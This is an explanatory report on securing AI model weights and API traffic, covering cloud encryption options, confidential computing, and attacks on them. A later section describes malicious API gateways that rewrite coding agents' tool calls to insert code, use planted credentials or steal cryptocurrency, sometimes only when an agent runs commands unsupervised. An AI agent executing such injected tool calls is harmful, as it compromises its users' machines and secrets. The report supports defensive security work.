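The key service does not encrypt the model directly because that would be far too slow. Google designed its service to handle keys and limits each request to 64 KiB. Sending a 140 GB model through it would take more than two million requests.

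Google recommends storing the wrapped key near the data. A thief who copies both still cannot read the model without permission to use the master key, and the owner can give that permission to far fewer people than can read the bucket. An employee who manages backups, for example, can copy the files without being able to run the model. The key service can also log each request to unwrap a key, which gives the owner a second record to examine after a suspected theft.

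Google Cloud advises owners to generate a new data key whenever they write data, and to replace master keys regularly and after any suspected incident. Replacing a master key takes little computation because the owner has to re-encrypt only the small data keys. The owner must also retire the old master key, since it can still decrypt old copies of the data keys it encrypted.

Replacing the master key does not help if an intruder has already unwrapped a data key, because the intruder can keep that key and use it on any copy of the same encrypted file. The owner then has to encrypt the model again with a new data key, and even this does not protect a copy that the intruder has already downloaded. Encryption also adds a risk for the owner, because nobody can recover the weights if the owner loses the only master key.

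### Disk encryption and default server-side encryption

Disk encryption covers everything a computer writes to its drive, so someone who removes the drive from a server cannot read the model stored on it. While the server is running, however, its operating system has the key and decrypts files for any program allowed to open them, so an intruder who has logged in can still take the model.

Server-side encryption gives similar protection in cloud storage. The storage service encrypts each file as it arrives and decrypts it for anyone with permission to read it. By default, the provider holds the keys. Amazon gives each file its own key and protects that key with a root key, which it regularly replaces. Google's default keys "might be shared among customers", according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption*, and customers cannot control or replace them.

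AWS's *Protecting data with server-side encryption* says that for a reader with permission, there is "no difference in the way you access encrypted or unencrypted objects". Readers with permission include anyone with a signed link or a stolen credential.

The November 2025 attack, in which an intruder found access keys in public buckets, took place on Amazon's cloud. Amazon has automatically encrypted all new uploads since January 2023, so unless the files were older than that, they were encrypted on Amazon's disks, and the storage service decrypted them for the intruder.

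When Amazon introduced server-side encryption in 2011, the security research firm Securosis said it protected customers from only one thing, "hard drives lost or stolen from Amazon". That is still true of the default setting. The protection has some value, since data centres discard many drives, but no theft or exposure described so far involved a stolen drive.

### Keys that the customer controls

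Amazon's customers can have its storage service encrypt a model using a master key that they control in the key management service. A user then needs permission both to read the file and to decrypt with that key, and AWS checks both when the user requests a download. If someone opens the bucket to the public by mistake, strangers still cannot read the model, because they have no permission to use the key.

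Once a stored model is encrypted, a stolen credential works only if it has permission both to read the file and to use the decryption key. Many credentials don't have both, but the service account that loads the model onto the inference servers must, so stealing that account's credentials is still enough. Someone with a signed link also doesn't need their own permission to use the key if the link's creator had it, because the link carries its creator's permissions.

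Turning this option on protects only files added to the bucket afterward. AWS leaves existing files under their old encryption until the customer copies them back into the bucket with the new setting. A company that changes the setting halfway through a training run could therefore have older checkpoints that can still be read without the key.

AWS also sells two-layer encryption, which uses one key from the key management service and another that the storage service manages. Both layers are on the server side, so AWS removes both for an authorised reader. The second layer can satisfy a rule that requires two layers, but it does not stop a thief who has a working credential.

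Customers can instead keep the key themselves and send it with every request to read or write a file. AWS uses the key to encrypt or decrypt the file. Someone who steals only a cloud credential can't read the file, but the software that loads the model needs both the credential and the key, so an intruder on the machine running it may find them together.

AWS and Google now discourage customers from using this option. In April 2026, AWS began disabling it by default on new buckets, and on existing buckets in accounts that had no files encrypted this way. Google still accepts such keys for some services, but notes that customers can import their own keys into its key management service instead.

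### Client-side encryption

With client-side encryption, the owner encrypts the model before uploading it. The storage service receives only the encrypted file and has no key, so it can't decrypt the model for anyone. According to Google's *I want to use client-side encryption with a cloud KMS*, the Tink software library automates this process by generating a data key, encrypting the data locally, having a key management service encrypt the key, and attaching the encrypted key to the encrypted data.

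A model's owner can keep the file and the master key with different companies. Google says its key service can protect data that customers store with other cloud providers or on their own premises. This separation matters most when an intruder becomes an administrator, as happened in the November attack, because an administrator can often grant permission to use a master key in the same account. If the master key is in a separate account or with another provider, the intruder has to break in there too.

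Client-side encryption also protects an upload that goes to an attacker's bucket, as could happen through the Vertex AI flaw. Default server-side encryption does not, because the storage service encrypts the file under the settings of the attacker's bucket. On Amazon's storage, an upload request can instead specify the victim's key, and an attacker who received the file would then need the victim's permission to decrypt it.

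The drawback is that the machine that runs the model has to decrypt it first, which normally leaves the weights readable in that machine's memory. A company that operates its own inference servers can add a decryption step, but a customer of a managed platform usually cannot, because the platform requires an ordinary model file in the bucket.

### Why a large model needs several encryptions

Google Cloud recommends AES-GCM, a form of authenticated encryption, for encrypting the data itself. Dworkin (2007), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, specifies it for NIST, the US standards agency. The encryption function has four inputs:

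- the secret key
- the plaintext, which is the data to encrypt
- a nonce, also called an initialization vector, which is a value that must never repeat under the same key and is usually 12 bytes long
- optional additional data, such as a file name, which stays readable but which nobody can change without detection

It outputs the ciphertext, which is exactly as long as the plaintext, and a tag of up to 16 bytes. To decrypt, the recipient supplies the key, nonce, additional data, ciphertext and tag. If the tag matches the other inputs, the function returns the plaintext. Otherwise it returns an error.

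One call to this function can encrypt just under 64 GiB because GCM numbers each 16-byte block with a 4-byte counter. AES can process only 16 bytes at a time, so GCM appends the counter to the 12-byte nonce, encrypts the resulting 16 bytes, and combines the random-looking output with the first 16 bytes of the file. It then adds one to the counter and does the same for the next 16 bytes.

Four bytes can hold 2³² different values. GCM reserves the value 1 for computing the tag and stops before the counter returns to 0, which leaves 2³² − 2 values for the file:

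(2³² − 2) × 16 bytes = 68,719,476,704 bytes ≈ 68.7 GB

If the counter kept going, it would repeat earlier values and produce the same random-looking bytes again. An attacker could then combine the two parts of the ciphertext that were encrypted with the same bytes, cancelling those bytes out. The result would be the two parts of the original file combined with each other, which can reveal much of their content.

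A 140 GB model is a little more than twice the limit, so its owner has to encrypt it in at least three pieces. A one-terabyte model needs at least 15.

The counter restarts with each piece, so each piece needs a different nonce unless it has its own key. A repeated nonce would expose the affected data, as a repeated counter would. It would also probably let an attacker work out an internal value that GCM uses to compute tags, and then alter the encrypted file without detection. Dworkin calls unique nonces "almost as important as the secrecy of the key".

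Software can generate nonces by counting upwards or by choosing them at random. For random nonces, Dworkin limits each key to 2³² encryptions, about 4.3 billion, to keep the chance of a repeat very small. Encrypting the example model in 1 MiB pieces would take about 133,500 encryptions, far below this limit, but a master key that wraps billions of data keys could reach it. AWS avoids the problem by deriving a fresh key from the master key for each encryption.

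Small pieces also make loading easier. The recipient should not use any data from a piece until it has verified the tag for the whole piece, which takes a long time if the piece is 64 GiB. But separate tags do not by themselves show that the pieces are in the right order or from the same version of the model, so an attacker who can write to the bucket might swap two valid pieces or put back an old one. The owner can prevent this by including each piece's position and the model's version in the additional data.

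The size limit may eventually disappear. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes a wider variant of GCM with an 8-byte counter, which could in principle encrypt any existing model without splitting it. NIST has not yet published a draft, so owners still have to split large models.

### CryptoTensors

Ordinary file encryption is awkward for models because loading software does not always need the whole file. With a Safetensors file, the software can use the header to find and load only the tensors it needs. If the owner encrypts the whole file, the software has to decrypt all of it before it can find those tensors.

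*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that encrypts each tensor separately and leaves the header readable. Each tensor has its own random data key and nonce, and a master key encrypts all the data keys. The header contains the encrypted data keys, the nonces and tags, the conditions for releasing the master key, and a digital signature that reveals any change to the header.

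To open an encrypted model, the loading software checks the header's signature and then any conditions that apply to the local machine. It requests the master key from a key service, sending the header and information about the machine, such as a device identifier or a signed hardware report. The key service checks the signature and its own conditions, and returns the master key if the machine meets them. The software then decrypts each tensor when the program first uses it and keeps the result in memory to avoid decrypting it again.

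The readable header still helps a thief work out the model's architecture, because it shows the name, shape and number type of every tensor.

Zhu and colleagues tested the format on six Qwen3 language models with between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters. The machine had 512 GB of memory and a conventional hard disk, and they ran each test 20 times. They loaded the models with PyTorch and with NumPy, a general-purpose library for numerical work, and then with Transformers and vLLM, two programs that run language models. Encryption made loading slower in every case:

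| Software | 0.6B, unencrypted | 0.6B, encrypted | 32B, unencrypted | 32B, encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy | 0.95 s | 2.03 s | 41.4 s | 95.0 s |
| PyTorch | 0.06 s | 2.00 s | 1.57 s | 95.3 s |
| Transformers | 1.17 s | 2.71 s | 21.2 s | 107.7 s |
| vLLM | 0.34 s | 2.07 s | 7.64 s | 111.9 s |

Encryption made the 32B model take a little over twice as long to load with NumPy, but about 61 times as long with PyTorch. The encrypted model took almost the same time in both, so the difference comes from how long the unencrypted model takes to load. NumPy copies each tensor into a new object even without encryption. PyTorch can use unencrypted data in place, which takes very little time, but it can't do this with encrypted data.

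Decryption accounted for only a small part of the delay. Zhu and colleagues timed each step for one tensor of about 300 MiB. In PyTorch, the whole process took 0.41 seconds. Decryption took 0.055 seconds, or about 14% of the total, copying the encrypted data took 45%, and converting the result into a usable Python object took 41%. The proportions in NumPy were almost the same. At the measured speed, decrypting a 140 GB model would take about 25 seconds, not counting the copying.

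The very large PyTorch figure also depends on how fast the machine could read the file. The 32B model has about 65 GB of weights, which a conventional hard disk would need at least four minutes to read. The unencrypted model loaded in 1.57 seconds, so the machine must have been reading a copy left in memory by an earlier run. If a server first had to read the model from a hard disk, an extra minute and a half would be a much smaller proportion of the total loading time.

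With PyTorch, the extra copies also tripled peak memory use for the 32B model, from about 60 GiB to 181 GiB. Saving the model took 150 seconds instead of 77, which would matter more to a company that saves checkpoints throughout a training run. Encryption added only 178 KB to the size of the 32B model's files.

Zhu and colleagues report that encryption slows model loading in vLLM by an average factor of about eight, but their measurements range from six for the smallest model to 20 for the 14B model, with an average of about 13. However, a server loads a model once and may then run it for days. After loading, vLLM generated 42.9 tokens per second with the encrypted 32B model and 43.1 with the unencrypted one, and GPU memory use did not change. The delay would be a problem mainly for services that often start new servers to meet sudden demand.

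Owners can reduce the overhead by encrypting only some tensors. In a test on the 8B model, encrypting a random 10% of the tensors increased saving time by about 5%. Zhu and colleagues suggest encrypting only the proprietary or specially trained parts of a model, and claim this gives strong confidentiality. The test measured only time and memory, so it doesn't show how useful the other 90% would be to a thief. The suggestion makes most sense for a company that has changed a few parts of an open model, because the remaining parts are already public.

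### What CryptoTensors leaves to the key service

Zhu and colleagues assume that a thief has the whole file but none of the keys, and that the key service is trustworthy. They do not examine how the key service is protected or how keys are delivered. This is reasonable in a study of a file format, but the security of CryptoTensors depends on both. The tests measured speed and memory. The researchers plan to demonstrate the format with a remote key service in later work.

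The master key is also more exposed than in ordinary envelope encryption. Google's key service unwraps a data key without releasing the master key, but a CryptoTensors key service sends the master key to the machine that loads the model. An intruder on that machine, or a dishonest customer, could save the key and decrypt every tensor in the file. They could also change the loading software to ignore the local conditions. The key service's conditions are harder to bypass, but they apply only until it releases the key.

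Another weakness is that the loading software treats any file without the encryption fields as an ordinary Safetensors file, so an attacker who can replace the file could make the software load an unencrypted model. Safetensors files cannot contain code, but the substitute's weights could make the model give wrong or harmful answers. An owner can prevent this by configuring servers to reject unencrypted models. The servers should also accept signatures only from a key they already trust, because the file's header specifies where to find the signing key.

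Besides CryptoTensors, Intel's OpenVINO and Microsoft's Windows ML can run encrypted models, and Tensorizer, from the cloud company CoreWeave, encrypts models in chunks for fast loading. According to Zhu and colleagues, OpenVINO and Windows ML work only with certain file types and their own software, while Tensorizer uses its own format and has limited key management. Zhu and colleagues are promoting CryptoTensors as an alternative, but its compatibility is a real advantage, since software that loads models through the Safetensors library can use the CryptoTensors library instead with little or no change.

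### Four attacks on an encrypted model

The table shows whether an attacker can read the model under each kind of encryption. The stolen credential gives read access to the bucket. The last column lists what else an attacker needs if they already have the master key or permission to use it.

| Encryption | Open bucket | Stolen credential | Diverted upload | Stolen master key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
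| Disk encryption | Readable | Readable | Readable | Also needs the drive |
| Server-side, provider holds the key | Readable | Readable | Readable | Also needs the provider's drives |
| Server-side, customer controls the key in a key service | Unreadable | Readable if the credential can also use the key | Readable, unless the upload specifies the customer's key | Also needs permission to read the bucket |
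| Server-side, customer sends the key with each request | Unreadable | Unreadable without the customer's key | Unreadable | Also needs permission to read the bucket |
| Client-side, including CryptoTensors | Unreadable | Readable if the credential can also obtain or use the key | Unreadable | Also needs a copy of the encrypted file |

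## Can a model stay protected while it runs?

Encrypting a stored model does not protect it while it runs, because the server has to decrypt the weights into its memory to use them. Administrators and intruders can read them there, and so can the cloud provider through its hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among several customers.

Homomorphic encryption calculates directly on encrypted numbers. Multi-party computation splits the numbers among machines that must keep exchanging messages. Both would avoid decryption but add a great deal of work to every step. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), homomorphic encryption and similar ideas are not yet usable at the scale and speed that AI inference needs.

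The practical alternative is confidential computing, which decrypts the weights only inside memory that the hardware closes off from the rest of the machine.

### Attested key release

In confidential computing, the processor encrypts part of its memory with a key that it does not share with the hypervisor or the host's operating system. The protected environment, often called a trusted execution environment (TEE), can hold a single program or a whole virtual machine.

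Even with the memory closed off, an attacker who controls the server could start a protected environment containing a program that decrypts the weights and sends them out, so the owner needs to know which program is inside before releasing the key. The hardware provides this information in an attestation, a signed report with a cryptographic fingerprint of the loaded software.

Pattern Labs, an AI security company now called Irregular, and Anthropic set out a design that works as follows:

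1. The server starts the protected environment, and the hardware computes the fingerprint of the software inside.
2. The program inside creates a temporary key pair, and the hardware signs an attestation containing the fingerprint and the temporary public key.
3. The program sends the attestation to the owner's key service, along with the model's wrapped data key.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program.
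5. If both are correct, the key service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back.
6. The program recovers the data key and decrypts the weights inside the protected environment.

The temporary private key never leaves the protected environment, so the server's administrator can pass these messages along without learning the data key. A stolen cloud credential is also much less useful, because the key service releases the data key only if the request comes from the approved program on protected hardware.

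With a secure enclave, the model's owner no longer has to trust the company that runs the server, but does have to trust the company that made the chip. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes separating these two roles as the purpose of the technology.

Large models run on GPUs, so the protection has to cover the GPUs too. NVIDIA's H100 and newer B200 GPUs have a confidential mode that works with a protected virtual machine on the main processor. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, then encrypts them again and sends them to the GPU, which decrypts them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a design in which only the GPU can obtain the key. The main processor then forwards data it cannot read, so the owner has to trust less software.

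### Mistakes that would release the key

The owner can use the cloud provider's key service, which is convenient and may already support attestation checks. But an intruder with administrator rights in the owner's account could exempt themselves from the check, and the provider could bypass it.

Running the key service on a separate machine avoids this problem, but the owner then has to build it securely and check attestations correctly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also consider putting the key service inside the protected environment, so the key never leaves it. They say RAND's standards effectively require this for SL4 and SL5, the two highest of its five security levels, meant to withstand state-sponsored groups and the most capable states.

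An approved program can also leak the weights, through a bug or because someone tampered with it before approval. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that the model's owner and the service provider both be able to inspect the source code and independently build an identical file from it. The owner also has to withdraw approval from old versions. Otherwise, an attacker could start an old version with a known flaw, let it obtain the key, and use the flaw to take the weights.

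### The cost in speed

Two studies each compared the same hardware with confidential computing on and off. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested a single H100 in Google's cloud. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a server with eight B200s.

| Hardware | Model | Workload | Slowdown |
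|---|---|---|---|
| 1 H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 requests per second | 15% |
| 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | Mostly generating text, tuned settings | About 1.5% |
| 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | Mostly generating text, tuned settings | About 3% |
| 8 B200s | In-house models with over 40 billion parameters | Training | 10–13% |

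The H100 figures show the drop in total tokens per second. Wang and colleagues report the same drops as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the slower, protected speed. Users also waited 21.8% longer for the first token with Mistral-7B and 27.8% longer with Qwen3. The protected Qwen3 service reached its maximum speed at 32 simultaneous requests, while the unprotected one kept getting faster until about 40. Wang and colleagues suggest planning for 15–25% extra capacity.

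The low B200 figures depend on how the software is set up. With the standard version of SGLang, a program for serving language models, a single B200 lost 35–39% of its speed. Patches and better settings cut the loss to below 1%.

Asad and Grunseid traced the difference to communication, since the GPU's calculations barely slowed down. Each instruction from the main processor to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without. They simulated one step of text generation that needed about 181 such instructions, and protection made it take 2.4 times as long. When the software recorded the whole step in advance and submitted it as one unit, the slowdown was only 4%. The hardware also encrypts traffic between GPUs, which accounts for the whole slowdown in training, and better settings do not remove that slowdown.

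Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in a low figure, but they state the configuration behind each result, so others can check them. The gap between the studies may come from the newer GPUs, the tuning or both. Wang and colleagues did not measure where the time went, so their results don't show which.

### Physical attacks on protected memory

In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the memory encryption of current Intel and AMD servers. The attacker needs control of the server's operating system, and physical access to fit a device between a memory module and its slot. An earlier estimate put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts.

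The device sees only encrypted data, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data in the same memory location always produces the same ciphertext. Someone who watches the traffic can recognise repeated values and gradually work out secrets. Intel's earlier design for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it supported only 512 MB of protected memory, while the server version supports up to a terabyte.

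Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from an Intel server that had all its security updates. Intel's attestation system relies on this key, so they could then sign a false attestation for any software on any machine. They also ran a workload without protection and passed NVIDIA's attestation check using a report from a different computer. They extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors.

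A false attestation could cause a key service to release a model's key, although Chuang and colleagues did not steal a model. If the service accepts any genuine Intel processor, an attacker could break into a server of their own and use that server's key to impersonate the approved program. Guards at the victim's data centre would not prevent this. The attacker would still need a copy of the encrypted model and any credential that the key service also requires.

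The owner can reduce this risk by releasing keys only to specific processors known to be in a secure building. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting lists of such processors or checks on a machine's location.

Intel and AMD do not plan to fix the problem. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes physical attacks of this type as out of scope, as the company did with two similar attacks on older servers, WireTap and Battering RAM. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can change the memory encryption in existing processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also offers no mitigation because the company considers such attacks out of scope. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for a different physical attack that the company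 also considered out of scope.

These exclusions matter most when a model runs on a customer's premises, where the customer would have plenty of time to attach equipment to the server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this as one use of confidential computing, since the customer could run the model without being able to copy it. They also note that RAND requires protection against physical attacks at SL4 and SL5, which Intel and AMD say is outside the scope of their products.

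Other attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, a 2026 attack that lets a malicious cloud host read and change the memory of a virtual machine protected by AMD's technology and forge its attestation. The researchers said it worked every time. AMD's exclusion of physical attacks does not apply here, because confidential computing is meant to stop a malicious host. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing patterns in encrypted data.

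### CloakLM

CloakLM, published by Jain, Go and Mahajan in June 2026, leaves the weights readable in GPU memory but scatters them, so that someone who copies the raw memory cannot easily reassemble the model. They designed it to counter two earlier attacks. In Hermes, an attacker with a device on the link between the main processor and the GPU reconstructed a neural network exactly from the recorded traffic. In TunnelS, a different host with modified drivers copied the contents of GPU memory while the model kept running.

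Both attacks are easier because serving software normally stores a model in large unbroken blocks and in a predictable order. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and places each 2 MB piece at a random location in memory. It can move the pieces again while the model is in use. It also fills the link to the GPU with dummy traffic, which slows copying.

Jain and colleagues assume that the attacker can obtain raw data but has not compromised the server's operating system, drivers or hypervisor. An attacker who has compromised any of these can look up where each piece is. CloakLM therefore does not protect against an intruder with administrator rights or a cloud provider that misuses its hypervisor, and it cannot replace confidential computing.

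Researchers tested CloakLM on L40S GPUs with models of 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters. In the test based on TunnelS, they reconstructed up to 11 GB of an ordinary Llama model from copied memory in about eight hours. With CloakLM, they could not reconstruct even 64 MB in the same time. Dummy traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 GB from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

Reproducing Hermes requires special hardware, so Jain and colleagues emulated it in software on a small classifier. Without CloakLM, they recovered the classifier exactly. With the layers shuffled, the copy's accuracy fell from about 90% to 50%, no better than guessing between the two possible answers.

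CloakLM did not measurably slow text generation when it moved the pieces at most once every 1,000 steps. The dummy traffic added 9.1 seconds to the loading time of the 8-billion-parameter model and 35.5 seconds to that of the 30-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 80 seconds longer to load.

The memory test probably overstates the protection. The simulated thief tried different arrangements of the pieces until the model gave a known correct answer. A 64 MB model has 32 pieces, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways, too many to try. But the numbers inside each piece are still readable, so a thief might be able to match pieces by their contents. If the stolen model is a modified version of an open one, for example, comparing each piece with the published weights could show where it belongs. Jain and colleagues did not report testing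 this, and they acknowledge that determined attackers may find ways around CloakLM.

Jain and colleagues also argue that confidential computing leaves GPU memory exposed, because NVIDIA's protection controls who can read the memory but does not encrypt its contents. Asad and Grunseid say the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that the GPU decrypts the data and keeps it unencrypted in its private memory, which supports Jain and colleagues. Confidential computing's very small effect on the GPU's calculations also fits this account but does not prove it.

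Even if Jain and colleagues are right, the gap in protection is narrow. Confidential computing encrypts the link that Hermes monitors, and its access controls are meant to block the kind of copying that TunnelS performs. An attacker would have to bypass those controls in the GPU's firmware or read the memory chips directly. The H100 and B200 have these chips in the same package as the processor, so there is no memory slot for a device like the one used in TEE.fail. Jain and colleagues did not demonstrate either attack or use confidential computing in their tests.

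The CloakLM paper also points out that NVIDIA's protection does not cover the ordinary networks between racks of servers, and that one unprotected machine in a cluster is enough to break the protection. The network gap is a real limit for models spread across many racks, but CloakLM does not encrypt that traffic either.

CloakLM is most useful where confidential computing is switched off, and Jain and colleagues say most inference runs without it. They attribute this to a slowdown of about 10–20%, but Asad and Grunseid's results suggest that confidential computing, which gives stronger protection, slows newer GPUs much less.

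## How can API responses be intercepted?

An API response usually crosses several TLS connections between the inference server and the user's application. Each connection encrypts the text only between two machines, and both of those machines can read it. Suppose a programmer at a large company uses a coding assistant that reaches a commercial model through a third-party gateway. The response may pass through five places where a TLS connection ends, in this order:

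| Where TLS ends | Who usually runs it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Load balancer | The model's provider | Spreads requests over many inference servers |
| Content delivery network | A contractor of the provider | Connects users through nearby machines and absorbs attacks |
| Third-party gateway | A reseller, or the customer | Forwards requests to models from several providers |
| Inspection proxy | The programmer's employer | Checks employees' traffic for malware and leaked data |
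| Application | The programmer | Displays the answer or acts on it |

Many API responses pass through an intermediary that can decrypt them, such as a content delivery network or an employer's inspection proxy. The content delivery network can decrypt the traffic because it holds a certificate for the provider's domain, with the provider's consent. An inspection proxy makes its own certificate for that domain, which employees' computers accept because the employer has installed its own certificate authority on them.

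Any of these machines may also write prompts and responses to a log for billing, debugging or detecting abuse. An intruder who gets into the log can read old conversations without intercepting anything.

What an attacker can learn depends on where they intercept the traffic. Someone on the same Wi-Fi network, or at the internet provider, can record encrypted packets and see their size and timing but not the text. An attacker who impersonates the model's server can read whatever the application sends, provided the application accepts the attacker's certificate. The operator of a gateway can read everything without breaking encryption, because the customer chose to connect to it. Intercepting traffic at any of these points does not give the attacker the model's weights, since API responses do not contain them.

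### The Azure OpenAI domain

In late 2024, Unit 42 found that a domain name meant for customers of Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, led to an address outside Microsoft's network. According to Unit 42's *Lost in Resolution*, Azure's website rejected any custom name that another customer already had, but its API let several customers share one name, "test". DNS, the directory software uses to look up a server's network address by name, directed that name to 66.66.66.66, an address belonging to an internet provider unconnected with Azure.

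Whoever controlled that address could have received requests, which contain prompts, sometimes data files, and the API key that identifies the customer. They would not automatically have received responses, because the requests never reached the customer's model. An attacker would have needed another route to the model to send back a real answer, and without one the customer would have seen the service fail.

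Unit 42 describes an attacker listening for HTTP calls but does not discuss certificates. Over unencrypted HTTP, the attacker could have read each request as it arrived. Over HTTPS, the application checks that the server has a valid certificate for the hostname before sending the prompt and the key. A server without such a certificate would have received neither, unless the customer had turned off the check, as programmers sometimes do during testing.

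An attacker who has changed an API's DNS records to point to their own server might also obtain a genuine certificate for the domain. Certificate authorities often look up the domain in DNS and issue a certificate to whoever controls the server they find there. The domain's owner can make this harder with a DNS record that lists the only authorities allowed to issue certificates for it.

Certificates also do not help when the attacker has registered the name through the cloud provider. While researching abandoned resources, Surana and Gamazo Sanchez registered an unclaimed Azure storage name. Microsoft's certificate covers every name of that type, so a program connecting to it over HTTPS would have accepted the researchers' storage account as genuine.

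Unit 42 reported the Azure OpenAI problem on 28 October 2024 and found two days later that Microsoft had fixed it. Microsoft deleted the DNS record, which it had used for internal work. The name now leads either to a genuine Azure service or nowhere. Unit 42 does not report that anyone intercepted customers' traffic.

### Malicious gateways

Customers use gateways, also called routers or relays, to reach many models through one connection, to pay less, or to get models that are unavailable in their region. The gateway decrypts each request, chooses a provider, and forwards the request over a new TLS connection. It also decrypts the response and re-encrypts it for the customer, so it can read and change both. According to *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026), no provider signs its responses in a way that would reveal a change.

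A changed response is most dangerous when the customer uses an AI agent. Agents act through tool calls, which are instructions to run a command, edit a file or install software. If a gateway rewrites a tool call, the customer's machine may run the attacker's command without anyone reading it first.

Liu and colleagues tested 28 paid gateways, bought through shops on Taobao and similar sites, and 400 free ones from public communities. Crosley, in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, explains that they ran a coding agent through each gateway in an isolated environment and carried out every tool call that came back. They also planted credentials as bait. They found that:

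- nine gateways, one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code
- 17 gateways used a planted Amazon cloud credential
- one gateway took cryptocurrency from a planted wallet

Two of the gateways that inserted code tried to avoid detection. One waited for 50 requests before inserting code. The other inserted code only when the agent was running commands without asking its user and the project was written in Rust or Go.

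About 2% of the gateways inserted code and 4% used the Amazon credential. These figures may not apply to established companies' gateways, since many in the sample were free services of unknown origin. They also undercount spying, because a gateway that only copies conversations leaves no sign the customer can see.

Even an honest gateway may expose its customers, because it may buy its access from someone else. Liu and colleagues also set up poorly secured decoy services and waited for others to send traffic through them. The decoys received two billion tokens of traffic, including 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking its user, so a malicious operator could probably have taken over those users' machines.

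Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 gateways that sold access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They found no inserted code in 3,332 responses to requests about programming and software setup. This is compatible with the earlier result, because if 2% of gateways insert code, a random sample of 20 would contain none of them about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues also sent single requests without credentials or a working agent, which would not have triggered a gateway that inserts code only for valuable targets.

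However, some gateways changed the service in other ways. Four returned tool calls that the request had forbidden, but none did so in a second round of tests 11 to 18 days later. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API counted for the same request. These gateways might have added hidden text to the prompt or inflated the count, and customers cannot tell which.

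Seven of the ten cheaper gateways and two of the ten others gave answers that differed in accuracy from the official model's. At one cheap gateway, "Claude Opus 5" got 41% of the test questions right, while the official model got all of them right. The gap was almost as large in the second round. Secretly substituting a cheaper model would produce this result, but so could changing the instructions or settings.

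Customers can reduce the danger by blocking tool calls that aren't on a list of permitted actions, one of the defences Liu and colleagues evaluated. This limits what a gateway can make the agent do, but the gateway can still read the conversation. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes a gateway called AEGIS, which decrypts traffic only inside a protected environment like those used for model weights. The customer's software checks the environment's attestation before sending anything, so the gateway's operator should never see the text. AEGIS blocked all four types of gateway attack in the paper's tests. A forged attestation, as in TEE.fail, could defeat it.

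### The LiteLLM compromise

Customers who run their own gateway instead of using a reseller still have to trust the gateway's software. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, has more than 95 million downloads a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes code that searched a machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a domain resembling LiteLLM's own. Installing one of the malicious versions, 1.82.8, was enough to start the theft (Willison, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, 2026). LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made package that many companies use to run the gateway, did not include the malicious versions.

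The attackers probably got in through Trivy, a security tool that scans software for known flaws. LiteLLM's automated release system ran Trivy without requiring a specific version, and it stored LiteLLM's publishing credentials where every step of the release process could read them. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, believe a compromised copy of Trivy read those credentials (*Security Townhall Updates*, 2026). They have since begun to separate the steps and to replace permanent credentials with temporary ones.

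LiteLLM reports that PyPI blocked the packages after about 40 minutes, while a security alert titled *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* gives the time as three hours. It is safer to follow LiteLLM's advice, which covers anyone who installed the software during a period of more than five hours.

LiteLLM reported stolen secrets but did not mention intercepted responses. The attackers could have collected responses too, since code running on a gateway can read everything that passes through it. For the owner of a private model, the cloud credentials were the bigger danger because they might have given the attackers access to the stored weights.

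### What encrypted packets reveal

An observer who cannot decrypt a conversation can still learn something about it from the pattern of packets. Language models produce text one token at a time, and many services send each token, or a small group of tokens, as soon as it is ready. This is called streaming. It lets the user start reading immediately, but it also turns the response into a long series of small encrypted messages. The usual TLS ciphers do not hide a message's length:

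size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

If two messages are identical except that one carries "the" and the other carries "hospital", the second is five bytes longer. An observer can subtract the fixed overhead from each message's size to get the length of every token in the response, but not its letters.

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, used these lengths to guess the text. A huge number of possible sentences fit any sequence of lengths, so they trained a language model on the AI assistant's usual writing style to pick the likely ones, using the preceding sentences as context. In tests on ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, they accurately reconstructed 29% of responses and inferred the topic of 55%.

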